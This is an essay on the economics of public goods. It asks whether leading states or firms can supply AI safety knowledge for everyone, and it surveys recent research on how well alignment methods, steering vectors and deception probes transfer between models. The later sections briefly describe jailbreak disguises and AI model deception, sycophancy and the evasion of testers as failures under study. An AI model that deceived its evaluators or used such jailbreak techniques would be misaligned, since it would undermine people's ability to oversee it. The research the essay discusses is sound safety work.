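# Can Leading States or Firms Supply AI Safety Knowledge for Everyone Without a Global Body?

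## What a best-shot good is and why AI safety might be one

AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and to check whether they do. It produces three kinds of safety knowledge. An alignment method is a technique for making a model pursue the intended goals. An evaluation method is a procedure for testing what a model can do or how it behaves, and other people can rerun it. An evaluation result is what such a test found about one particular model, and outsiders may have to take it on trust. A few firms in a few countries build the most advanced models. These firms and their home states, the leaders, are best placed to produce all three.

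In economics, a best-shot good is one that a single capable party can supply for everyone. The stock example is asteroid defence, because one successful interception protects every country, including those that paid nothing towards it. If AI safety knowledge works the same way, a leading state or firm could protect everyone by discovering and publishing it. A global body, meaning an international institution open to all states with its own mandate, staff and budget, would then have little to add.

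### Public goods, club goods and free riding

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. The economist Scott Barrett uses the example of star-gazing in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing away from anyone else's, and if a town cuts its light pollution, every resident gets the darker sky.

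A club good, like a public good, is not used up when people use it, but its owner can shut people out. An academic journal is an example, since any number of people can read it but the publisher can refuse anyone without a subscription. The difference matters for AI because a safety method that a firm keeps in-house is a club good, and it becomes a public good only when the firm releases it.

Free riding means using a public good while leaving others to provide it. A household that leaves its floodlights on all night while its neighbours dim theirs still enjoys most of the darker sky. If enough households do this, the sky stays bright, though they all would have preferred it dark. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI developers. Safety work benefits everyone, but the firm that does it bears the costs,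 so firms left to themselves will probably do too little.

Inside a country, the state can break this pattern by force. It taxes people to pay for national defence and prosecutes those who evade. Nobody has that power over countries. The United Nations cannot tax them, and they join treaties only if they choose to. Barrett concluded in 2006 that global public goods have to be supplied voluntarily, and that how well this works varies enormously from good to good.

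### Sum, smallest effort, largest effort

Much of that variation comes from how separate efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good available to a community is the sum of what its members put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that there are other aggregation rules, or ways of turning each party's effort into the amount everyone gets, and singled out two of practical importance.

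Suppose three countries put 2, 3 and 10 units of effort into a shared project. If the project is a summation good, their efforts add up to a supply of 15. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way, since cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same benefit wherever it happens.

For a weakest-link good, the total is 2. For example, if each household on a low-lying island looks after one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, so the island is only as safe as its least diligent household makes it.

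If three countries contribute 10, 3 and 2 units to a best-shot good, the total is 10, and the two smaller contributions add nothing. If the country contributing 2 units quadrupled its effort to 8, the total would still be 10. Because only the strongest participant's effort counts, it makes no sense to seek a little more from everyone. Hirshleifer thought this rule tends to arise when there is one prize of overwhelming importance to the community and anybody's attempt might win it.

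Opinion divides on whether best-shot goods are easy to supply. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), a short piece in the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's magazine, *Econ Focus*, gives both sides. Wealthy countries have the most to lose economically from an asteroid strike and the most money to prevent one, so one of them may well act alone. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have been the most active funders of tracking and defence. But each capable country can also wait, hoping that another will go first. Hirshleifer was more pessimistic, concluding that undersupply tends to be worse under the best-shot rule than in the ordinary summation case, and milder under the weakest-link rule. The "best-shot" label therefore describes how much effort the world needs, and from how many places, but not whether anyone will make that effort.

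### Barrett's five types

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), applied these rules to international politics. He kept Hirshleifer's three under slightly different names (a best-shot good becomes a "single best effort" and a summation good an "aggregate effort") and added two types that depend on how states behave towards one another. The table below condenses his, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) reprinted in full.

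| Type | Supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Must countries cooperate? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The single best effort, by one country or by several together | Asteroid defence, knowledge, peacekeeping, stopping a disease outbreak at its source, geoengineering | In many cases, to decide what to do and who pays | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, preventing drug resistance, securing nuclear materials | Yes, to set minimum standards for all | Yes, except where coordination is enough |
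| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, to settle what each country does | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, bans on nuclear testing | Yes, to agree what not to do | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, for oil tankers, for cars | Yes, to choose the standard | No, once enough countries take part |

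Knowledge is in the top row, which is the standard reason for thinking that one leader could supply AI safety knowledge for the world. Barrett's main example in his Task Force chapter is the polio vaccine. Jonas Salk developed one version from killed virus and Albert Sabin another from weakened live virus. The March of Dimes, a private American foundation, funded the research on both. Americans did the work in America for Americans, and countries around the world now use the vaccines without anyone having had to negotiate a treaty. Barrett also cites a broader estimate by three economists, Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, that research spending in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in a single year, nearly half of what those countries received in official aid that year.

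But according to the same row of the table, countries must cooperate "in many cases", and people who borrow the idea tend to leave this out. The best effort can be a collective one. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, fits the best-shot pattern because it produces knowledge for everyone from one site, but a 1953 treaty created it and many governments fund it. Barrett doubts that any country would have found it worthwhile to build CERN alone. The subtitle of his chapter on single best efforts allows for supply either "unilaterally or minilaterally", that is, by one state or a small group of states. The world needs only one successful effort, but the best-shot rule doesn't determine how many parties must pay for it.

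In a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) was more doubtful still. He uses the example of GPS, which one country could build for its own reasons and which then serves travellers everywhere, unless someone adds a way to exclude them. Even goods like this, he writes, will tend to be undersupplied without coordination, because leaders would rather have another capable country bear the cost.

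Barrett's chapter qualifies the generalisation that knowledge is a best-shot good in two further ways. First, some knowledge is discrete, such as how to make a working vaccine, which a laboratory either knows or does not. Other knowledge builds up gradually through practice, and for that kind it is much less obvious that one large effort can replace many modest ones. Second, Barrett thinks the development of new energy technologies to limit climate change is not a best-shot good, and he concludes that governments have to cooperate on the basic science.

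His other qualification concerns how knowledge is used. Knowing how to make a vaccine is discrete, but vaccinating people is a summation good, in which each additional person protected adds to the benefit. A discovery can therefore fully succeed as a best-shot good and still do little if the people who need it never receive it.

### How the idea reached AI

In August 2016 AI Impacts published an essay that applied Barrett's scheme to what it called friendly AI, meaning a safe system that far exceeds human abilities and works for the benefit of humanity. The essay splits the problem in two. The technical part consists of the control problem (how to keep such a system under its makers' authority) and the value-loading problem (how to give it the values they intend). The essay classes these problems "in isolation" as a single best effort good, like asteroid defence, because some country will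 often find it in its own interest to solve them.

The social side is a problem of mutual restraint. A government that controlled such a system might keep the benefits for its own country or allies. Other governments would foresee this, treat the front-runner as a threat and rush to catch up, putting speed ahead of safety. The remedy would have to be restraint by every country able to build the technology, supported by treaties and by norms like the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The essay considers world government as a solution but judges it unlikely to exist in time.

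The technical half of the problem depends heavily on the social half. AI Impacts expected a substantial attempt at the technical problems only "if race dynamics were not present". On that reasoning, someone supplies the best-shot good only once mutual restraint is in place, and mutual restraint is one of the types of good for which Barrett thinks agreements are hard to enforce. The essay also assumes that governments run AI development, though AI Impacts acknowledged that industry was running it at the time, as it still is. A government protects a whole population and can justify spending on that scale, whereas a firm answers to customers and investors, so the expectation that someone will find the work worth doing needs new support when applied to firms.

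Blomquist and colleagues divided AI safety more finely, among three of the types. The sixteen researchers work at institutions that include the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Tsinghua University.

In one proposed classification, standards for assessing the safety of AI systems are an aggregate-effort good, because many parties have to help develop and observe them, or developers will move to wherever the rules are lightest. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link goods, since unsafe development in any one jurisdiction can endanger all the others, much as a disease can spread across borders. Fundamental technical advances are best-shot goods. They include formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification, and robustness techniques, which keep a system working properly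 under unusual or hostile conditions. The suggested approach to these advances is to concentrate resources on the key problems while making sure that the solutions can reach everyone.

Blomquist and colleagues sketch their classification in a short, hedged paragraph for each type, and their placement of assessment standards for AI is open to question. In Barrett's scheme, choosing a common standard is a coordination problem, in which countries mostly want to do what the others are doing and nobody has to police them. If AI assessment standards are like that, a standard written by one leader could spread with little pressure. If complying is expensive and a lax rival gains by ignoring the standard, Blomquist and colleagues are right to expect trouble. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the standard.

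Their classification still implies that a leader cannot do the whole job alone, because a laboratory in one country can work out a verification technique but cannot monitor AI development in every other country. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research also makes models more capable, which gives a state a reason to keep it from competitors.

### The argument in five steps

There is a serious case for relying on leaders. A leader needs safety knowledge for its own systems whatever anybody else does, so nobody has to force it to act. Once it has the knowledge, others can use it without leaving the leader with any less. Laggards can copy a published method for a tiny fraction of what it cost to discover, so it would be wasteful for each of them to discover it again. Creating a global body takes years of negotiation among states that disagree, and the body would then be paying for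 something the world was going to get anyway.

For that conclusion to follow, five things must all be true.

1. Someone pays. At least one leader, or a small group of them, gains enough from the knowledge to fund the work without waiting for everybody else.
2. The knowledge is the kind that is found once. A single strong effort is enough, and further efforts elsewhere would add little.
3. The finder shares it, in enough detail for others to act on.
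4. Others believe it, including governments and firms that distrust the finder.
5. Others use it, even where using it costs them money or time.

Polio shows how a best-shot good can succeed and where it gets difficult. With a foundation's funding, two research efforts in one country each produced a working vaccine, and the knowledge spread abroad. But in 1988, decades after the discoveries, polio still paralysed more than 350,000 people a year. Getting the vaccine to nearly everyone took a global body, the World Health Organization, which organised an eradication campaign that cut cases to about 1,900 in 2003 and the number of countries where the disease was endemic from more than 125 to 7.

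Sharing can also fail, even when no further research is needed. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and other countries lost the chance to prepare before it reached them. Shared findings may also be harder to trust in AI than in medicine. Doctors in any country can see for themselves whether a vaccine works, but a report that a model passed its safety tests may rest on the word of the firm that sells it, or of a rival state.

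Because all five steps must hold, moderate confidence in each gives fairly little confidence in the whole. If each had an independent four in five chance of holding, all five would hold only about one time in three. These figures are illustrative, and in practice the steps are matters of degree and affect one another. Different weaknesses also need different remedies. For example, money will not remove distrust, and publishing findings will not make a reluctant developer change its product. Each step therefore needs its own test, beginning with whether anyone will pay.

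## When one provider will pay for everyone

In Hirshleifer's notation, xᵢ is the effort that state (or firm) i puts into a public good, and X is the amount of the good that everyone then enjoys. The three aggregation rules become three short formulas:

- Summation: X = Σ xᵢ, the total of all the efforts.
- Weakest link: X = min xᵢ, the smallest effort.
- Best shot: X = max xᵢ, the largest effort.

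Each state benefits from all of X but pays only for its own contribution, xᵢ. Under the best-shot rule, a state gains nothing by adding to another state's effort, so in the simplest case either one state pays for everything or no state pays.

### One state with enough at stake

Suppose a piece of safety research, such as a reliable way to detect when a model deceives its testers, is worth $100 million to a large state, $30 million to a medium-sized one and $10 million to a small one.

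If the research costs 60, the large state pays for it and comes out 40 ahead. The other two pay nothing and gain 30 and 10. Together the three are better off by 80 without a treaty. The large state has no reason to wait for the others to pay, because neither would spend 60 on something worth 30 or 10 to it.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from a shared good that it would provide the good even if it had to pay the full cost. He also noticed that small members of such groups tend to rely on the large one to pay. Everyone still gets the good, though the arrangement may be unfair to the large member.

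Now suppose the research costs 110. The large state would lose 10 by paying for it, so no state pays alone, although the finding is worth 140 to the three of them. Olson calls this an "intermediate" group, one in which no member will pay the whole cost but there are few enough members for each to notice whether the others contribute. A deal between two of them is enough. If the large state pays 85 and the middle-sized one pays 25, they gain 15 and 5, and the small state still rides free. Barrett also allowed for this kind of supply by a small group of states.

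Somebody will pay for research alone if it is worth more to them than it costs, but the research is worth doing if its total value to everyone exceeds the cost. In the example, research that costs between 100 and 140 is worth doing, but nobody will pay for it alone. This range is wider when the benefits are spread more evenly. If fourteen states each valued the finding at 10, the total would still be 140, but no state would pay more than 10 by itself, so a cost of 11 would be enough to stop the research.

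A firm considers only its own accidents and customers, so the firm best able to do the research might value it at 40. If the research cost 60, the firm would not do it, though its home state would gain by paying the firm to.

### When two states could each pay

The large state in the example pays partly because it has nobody to wait for. Two equally placed states are in a harder position. Say that each values the finding at 100 and that either could supply it for 60. A state's net gain depends on what the other one does:

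| | The other state supplies | The other state waits |
|---|---|---|
| This state supplies | 40 | 40 |
| This state waits | 100 | 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. It has two obvious Nash equilibria, meaning situations in which neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. In each, one state supplies the finding and the other rides free. Either would be fine for the world, since the two states together gain 140. But each state prefers the equilibrium in which the other supplies the finding, and there is no difference between them that could settle which one does.

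If neither state can predict the other, each has to consider the probability p that the other will supply the finding. Supplying it oneself brings 40 for certain, and waiting brings 100 × p on average, so waiting is better when p is above 0.4 and worse when it is below. The two sides are in balance only when each supplies with probability 0.4, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium.

Both states wait 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and nobody does the research. Both do it 16% of the time, spending 120 on a finding that needed only 60. Exactly one state does it in the remaining 48% of cases. Each state gains 40 on average, the same as if it always did the research itself. Together they gain 80, when they could have gained 140 if exactly one of them always did the research.

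Adding a third state of the same kind makes it more likely that nobody supplies the finding. Waiting is then worth 40 only if there is a 40% chance that at least one of the other two supplies it, so each of the three does so with a probability of about 23%, and the chance that nobody does is about 46%. With ten such states, each supplies it about 6% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 57%. With n states that each value the finding at v and can supply it at cost c, that chance is (c/v) raised to the power n/(n−1), which rises towards c/v, here 60%, as n grows. A world with several closely matched leaders in AI is therefore not obviously better placed than a world with one.

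The probabilities represent each state's uncertainty about the other. Because the problem comes from this uncertainty, it can be solved. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) call the problem the "curse of symmetry", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and propose breaking the symmetry with a public signal. Suppose the two states agree to follow a public coin toss. Each then has an even chance of getting 40 or 100, so its expected payoff is 70 rather than 40. Nobody has to enforce the result. The state that loses the toss knows the other will wait, so it gets 40 if it supplies the finding and 0 if it refuses. Arce and Sandler think a treaty or an alliance could send such signals. It would need very little money or power, since it would only have to name whose turn it is.

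### Waiting for the other side to give in

A state that holds back from research this year can usually do it next year, but it goes without the finding in the meantime. Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition, since each side loses by waiting but hopes the other will give in. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) applied it to public goods in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*. In the model, as Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) explain in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, everyone gets the same value from the good, but each party knows only its own cost of providing it. Parties with higher costs hold out longer, so the one with the lowest cost eventually volunteers.

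That is better than the game of chicken, because the good does arrive and the cheapest provider supplies it. But it arrives late. Suppose that a finding would be worth 5 a year forever to each of two states, and that either could supply it for a single payment of 60. Both discount future gains at 5% a year, so the benefits are worth 100 to each state today. A state that waits a year loses 5 in benefits but gains 3 from keeping its 60 for a year longer, so waiting costs it about 2. In return, it gets some chance that the other state will supply the finding and save it the 60. A state does equally well by waiting or supplying when that chance is 2 in 60, or one in thirty, each year. If both states step in at that rate, the finding arrives after fifteen years on average.

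Bilodeau and Slivinski object that this kind of analysis cannot identify who will volunteer. A game with no end date has infinitely many equilibria, including, for each party, one in which that party volunteers at once. They show that an end date changes this. Suppose that states A and B would each gain 10 a year, with no discounting, from a finding that will be obsolete in ten years. A can supply it for 60 and B for 70. After three years, B will never pay, because fewer than seven years of benefit remain. A would still gain by paying then, and would do so because B won't. B can foresee this from the start, so it waits, since going without the finding for three years costs it 30 and supplying it costs 70. A can foresee that B will wait, and since A will end up paying anyway, it pays immediately.

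So the delay disappears, and other things being equal the volunteer is the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient one, or the one that will benefit from the good for longest. But this argument holds only if all parties know each other's costs and benefits. Rival AI firms and rival governments seldom do, so the version with hidden costs and real delays probably fits them better.

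There are two ways out that do not depend on good information. One is that the job may bring its own rewards. Bilodeau and Slivinski set aside posts whose perks outweigh their burdens, since volunteers for those are easy to find. They also mention people who might run for chair of a university department just to stop somebody else from getting the post. A state that wants the world to adopt its own way of testing models could be in that position, and would then hurry to go first.

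The other way out is a payment. *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2006) gives an example with two players who each have an income of 8. A player's welfare is the money it keeps multiplied by the amount of the public good. If only one of them provides the good, it does best by spending 4, which gives it a welfare of 4 × 4 = 16 and the free rider 8 × 4 = 32. If the player who expects to be the provider instead gives 4 to the other, their incomes become 4 and 12, and the richer player spends 6 on the good. The richer player's welfare is then 6 × 6 = 36 and the giver's is 4 × 6 = 24, so both are better off. The gift also removes any doubt about who will pay, since in this model a player with more than twice the other's income is the only one who will. The equivalent in AI would be one leader funding another leader's safety institute, which is easy enough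 to imagine between allies but hard between rivals.

### What people do in the laboratory

People in experiments free ride much less than theory predicts. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of this research, describes a simple case. Four students get $5 each and can put any part of it into an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among them. Each student gets back only 50 cents for every dollar they put in, so a purely selfish student would give nothing. Together, the four usually give between $8 and $12 of the possible $20.

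Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, suspected that the mismatch arose partly from assuming that efforts always add up. They expected free riding to be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. They ran experiments under all three rules in two formats. In the sequential format, one player chose first and the other saw that choice before responding. In the sealed-bid format, the players chose at the same time.

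For a best-shot good, it matters a great deal whether states choose in turn or by sealed bid. Suppose two states each value a finding at 100 and can supply it for 60. If one must announce its choice first, it can decline. The other then gains 40 by paying and 0 by declining, so it pays if it cares only about its own gain. The first state gets 100, and the finding is supplied because neither state has to guess what the other will do. With sealed bids, they are back in the game of chicken. Under the weakest-link rule, by contrast, the state that goes first has good reason to contribute, because it expects the other to match it.

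In the sequential experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer found strong support for the theory under all three rules, with the most free riding under the best-shot rule. With sealed bids, subjects made only partial progress towards the outcome the theory treats as ideal. The sealed-bid result is more worrying for AI, since leaders often do not know what safety work their rivals are doing.

Later work gives some reason for caution. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* lists the best-shot game among three in which "the simple theory with selfish players fails". In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) compared three sequential games with similar equilibria and found that play approached the equilibrium with experience in only two of them. One possible reason for such failures is resentment. A player whose partner has just declined to contribute can refuse to pay too, even though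 refusing costs it 40. Researchers already disagreed about how far theories of behaviour need to allow for people's sense of fairness when Prasnikar and Roth (1992) took up the question with experiments on sequential games in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*. A government might well feel the same resentment, since its voters may dislike paying for research that a rival uses for free, even if they gain from it themselves.

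Group size is another limit. According to Gillet and Van Vugt, Harrison and Hirshleifer's weakest-link result came from two-player games and held with three players, but results changed in larger groups. They were discussing only the weakest-link rule, but the calculations above suggest that uncoordinated best-shot supply should also worsen as the number of players grows.

### How much a lone provider supplies

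In the examples so far, a state either pays for the finding or does not. But states can fund more or less of most research, so one that pays can still stop too early.

Suppose the leader does x units of safety research at a total cost of x²/2, so the next unit costs about x. Suppose also that each unit is worth 10 to the leader and 15 to everyone else combined. The leader stops at x = 10, because another unit would cost more than the 10 it gets back. Each unit is worth 25 to the world as a whole, so the best amount is x = 25. The leader does 40% of the best amount because it receives 40% of the benefit.

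At x = 10 the leader spends 50 and gains 100, for a net gain of 50, and the others gain 150 at no cost. The world is better off by 200. At x = 25 the world would be better off by 312.5, but the leader would lose 62.5, spending 312.5 to gain 250. The others would have to pay the leader at least 112.5 to make the extra work worthwhile, and they could afford to, since the extra research is worth 225 to them. So there can be a strong case for cooperating to get more of a good even when a privileged group would get some of it without cooperation.

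The economist Varian reached the same conclusion in *System Reliability and Free Riding* about computer systems whose reliability depends on the efforts of several people. Under the best-shot rule, the provider supplies less than the best amount, and the gap widens as more parties benefit, because the best amount rises while the provider's own incentive stays the same. If ten countries each gained 10 per unit, the provider in the example above would still stop at 10, while the best amount would be 100.

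Varian also worked out that a provider would have reason to do the right amount of work if it had to pay a fine equal to everybody else's losses whenever the system failed. In the example, the fine would add the others' 15 per unit to the leader's own 10, so the leader would continue to 25. A government could in principle impose such a fine on a firm within its borders, but nobody could impose one on a state.

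Varian considers it obvious that only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost will contribute to a best-shot good. But Cornes and Hartley find that there can be several equilibria, each with a different sole provider, and the example supports them. Suppose that 8 of the others' 15 per unit goes to a single state, the runner-up, which can do the research as cheaply as the leader. If the runner-up does the work, it stops at x = 8, and the leader gains 80 at no cost, compared with only 50 if it did the work itself. The leader therefore lets the runner-up do it, and the world gets 8 units instead of 10.

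Varian's analysis of parties that move in turn supports the same conclusion. A first mover that values the good highly may leave the job to somebody who values it less, and the result is never more reliable than when the parties choose simultaneously. So a leader may not supply safety knowledge even if it is best placed to do so.

### When a second effort adds something

The formula X = max xᵢ counts only the largest effort, which is rarely realistic for research. With a better-shot good, the largest effort adds the most, but smaller ones still add something. Arce and Sandler classify the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines as better-shot because the second vaccine added to the benefits of the first, whereas Barrett used them to illustrate best-shot supply.

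Arce and Sandler illustrate the point with two parties that can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If one party contributes 2 units and the other contributes none, each gets a benefit of 7. If the other party adds one unit, each gets 9, so the extra unit is worth 4 to the pair and costs 2. The main provider's net gain rises from 3 to 5, but the helper's stays at 7 because its extra benefit equals the cost of the unit. Helping and not helping are therefore both equilibria, and the helper has no incentive of its own to choose the one that is better for the pair.

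Cornes and Hartley use a formula that covers the whole range between summation and best shot. Leaving out the weights they attach to each party, it is

X = (Σ xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ greater than 1.

If ρ were 1, the total would be the sum of the efforts. As ρ grows, the largest effort counts for more. Efforts of 10, 3 and 2 yield 15 when ρ is 1, about 10.6 when ρ is 2, and just over 10 when ρ is 4.

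For one standard type of preferences, Cornes and Hartley prove that once ρ is large enough, a better-shot good has exactly the same equilibria as the pure best-shot game, with a single contributor in each, even though additional contributions would count for something. To see why, suppose ρ is 2 and their two players, each with an income of 8, both spend 8/3 on the good. Together they produce about 3.8 units, and each has a welfare of about 20.1. A player who stopped contributing would keep all 8 of its income and still benefit from the other's 8/3, for a welfare of 21.3. So one of them drops out, and the other raises its spending to 4.

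Even where several contributors can coexist, adding more does not necessarily increase the amount of the good. Cornes and Hartley show that, provided ρ is not too close to 1, removing some contributors from such an equilibrium leaves another equilibrium with a larger X, because the remaining contributors more than make up for the loss. A second national programme of safety research may therefore add less than its budget suggests if the first country cuts back in response.

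Uncertainty is another reason to fund more than one effort. The best-shot formula treats effort as if it guaranteed a result, but research can fail. Suppose that each attempt to find a new alignment method has an independent 30% chance of success. With two attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. With three it is 66%, since all three fail only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. The method is still a best-shot good because the world needs only one success, but funding a single attempt would be a mistake.

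The number of attempts worth funding depends on what success is worth. Suppose that each attempt costs 15 and has a 30% chance of success, and that the three states again value a finding at 100, 30 and 10. The first attempt is then worth 30% of 140, or 42, to the three together. Each further attempt is worth less, because an earlier one may already have succeeded. The second is worth 29, the third 21 and the fourth 14, so three attempts are worth paying for. The large state counts only its own 100, so it values the first three attempts at 30, 21 and just under 15, and stops at two. The lone provider undersupplies attempts for the same reason that it undersupplies research in general.

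Running the three attempts one at a time and stopping at the first success would cost about 33 on average instead of 45. But this would take longer, which is a serious drawback if developers need the method before they release their next model.

These figures assume that the attempts do not fail for a common reason. Suppose all three teams rely on the same idea, which has an even chance of being sound, and each team has a 60% chance of making it work if it is. One team still succeeds 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is only 47%, because they all fail if the idea is unsound. A leader with enough money could get the full benefit of three attempts by itself if it backed three different ideas. Other countries' programmes are most useful when they pursue ideas that the leader has overlooked or rejected.

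## Which kinds of AI safety knowledge need to be found only once

Paying for several attempts makes sense while nobody knows which one will work. The argument for relying on leaders holds only if the search is over once one attempt has worked. That suggests asking, for each kind of safety knowledge, whether a second party's work on the same problem would add anything after one party has the knowledge and has published it. It would add nothing for a best-shot good, a little for a better-shot good, and about as much as the first party's work for a summation good.

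A second party can still contribute after the first has succeeded. The published method may not work on the second party's model, may stop working on the next generation of models, or may contain a mistake the finder missed. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how often these things happen.

### Whether an alignment method works on other models

An alignment method consists of an idea and the work of fitting that idea to a particular model. For example, one remedy for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, is to train the model on its own answers that were not sycophantic. A single team can publish that idea for every developer, but each developer still has to produce the answers, choose the training settings and check that the model has not become worse at other things. Alignment methods are close to best-shot goods if this work takes little effort,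 but publication saves other developers much less if it is most of the work.

Some of the best evidence for easy transfer comes from steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that developers add to a model's internal activity while it runs, to push its behaviour in one direction, such as towards refusing harmful requests. *Position* (2025), which argues for requiring leading AI firms to release small "analog" versions of their models, cites an experiment by Oozeer and colleagues. They learned vectors in minutes on open models with a billion or fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then moved them to much larger models. Across seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy, the transferred vectors typically came within 5 to 10% of vectors made on the larger model itself. The computing time cost less than $80. The paper's proposal works only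 if fixes transfer reliably, so the evidence it cites is probably on the favourable side.

Results from 2026 are less consistent. *PRISM* (2026) transferred steering vectors to larger models that could use software tools. The vectors cut the rate of unsafe actions by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 8 points in Ministral3-14B, but for Qwen3.5-27B the procedure for choosing steering strength selected no steering. It also tested vectors that push a model towards unsafe actions. In the Qwen model, a transferred vector raised the unsafe rate by 76 points, while a vector made from the model itself raised it by less than 1. In the Llama model, the transferred vector raised it by 28 points and the model's own vector by 77, so the results from either model would have been a poor guide to the other's.

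*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for steering models towards offering a safe alternative instead of flatly refusing, with similarly mixed results. On Mistral-7B, the method clearly improved answers to harmful requests on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) but barely improved them on another, and the model became noticeably worse at mathematics.

A model's design can also rule out direct transfer. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) could swap safety vectors only between models whose internal activity has the same number of dimensions. None of its original models matched, so it tested the swap on two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model became safer with the other's vector, and the smaller one did better with the larger one's vector than with its own.

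The broadest test covers training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by the American firm Anthropic, and worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, got a score and tried again.

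The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the training closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores from three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on one or more of them. A separate evaluator disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

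Chen and colleagues then applied the leading methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The gains held up for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and for almost all of them in Petri, an open-source tool that stages test conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is good evidence that a method found on one small model will work on a somewhat larger one. But the original models had only a few billion parameters, so even the largest models tested were still modest in size. They also did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which is how developers make a model more capable.

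An earlier Anthropic project, announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), found a method that worked on small models but failed on a commercial one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise systems cleverer than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two members of the team spent seven days tuning older methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working with two small Qwen models and data on which of two chat replies people prefer.

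The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and code. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspected that they had not drawn out the model's preferences well enough, having tried only one simple way of asking for them. The result shows that a near-perfect score on small models is a weak guide to results on a commercial one, though a single attempt with one method doesn't show that small-model findings fail at scale.

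Alignment methods are therefore better-shot goods. The first discovery is worth the most, and followers with similar models can use it with little extra work. The more their models differ from the discoverer's, the more work they have to do themselves.

### Reading a model's internal workings

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as the one that accompanies a deliberate falsehood. If deception produced the same pattern in every model, one laboratory could build a detector for everyone.

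*Rift* (2026) offers some support for that hope. A probe trained only on Qwen models also detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. However, the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the probe might have been detecting length. When the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length, the results across families were mixed.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on models of four sizes. On clean data the probes scored at least 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their scores collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training the probes on varied styles brought the scores back to about 0.98, even on styles not seen in training. So the first published probe was of little use outside its own test conditions, and a second researcher who tried it on other kinds of text would have added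 a good deal to what was known.

Researchers also look for circuits, the small parts of a model that do a particular job. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), transferring circuits from one model to another worked best within the Llama-3 family, particularly when the models were close in size. It worked less well for Qwen-2.5, though still better than chance. Transfer from a larger model to a smaller one was often easier than the reverse.

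The safety vectors swapped between the two Qwen models followed the same pattern. If it holds generally, it strengthens the case for relying on leaders, because their findings about large models would be useful to followers with smaller ones. Findings by outside researchers who have only small models would be less likely to apply to the leaders' systems. Interpretability is also a better-shot good. The technique for building a probe has to be invented only once, but researchers must check each probe, and often rebuild it, for each model family.

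### Tests, test results and incident reports

Evaluation methods look like the best candidate for a best-shot good, because one team can write a benchmark and put it online for everyone to run. But Chen and colleagues found that methods the agents had tuned against a single benchmark did not generalise, so they used several from different sources. Their jailbreak set disguises harmful requests by adding a string of characters that confuses the model, asking it to play a role, or rewording the request. A model can learn to resist one of these disguises but not the others.

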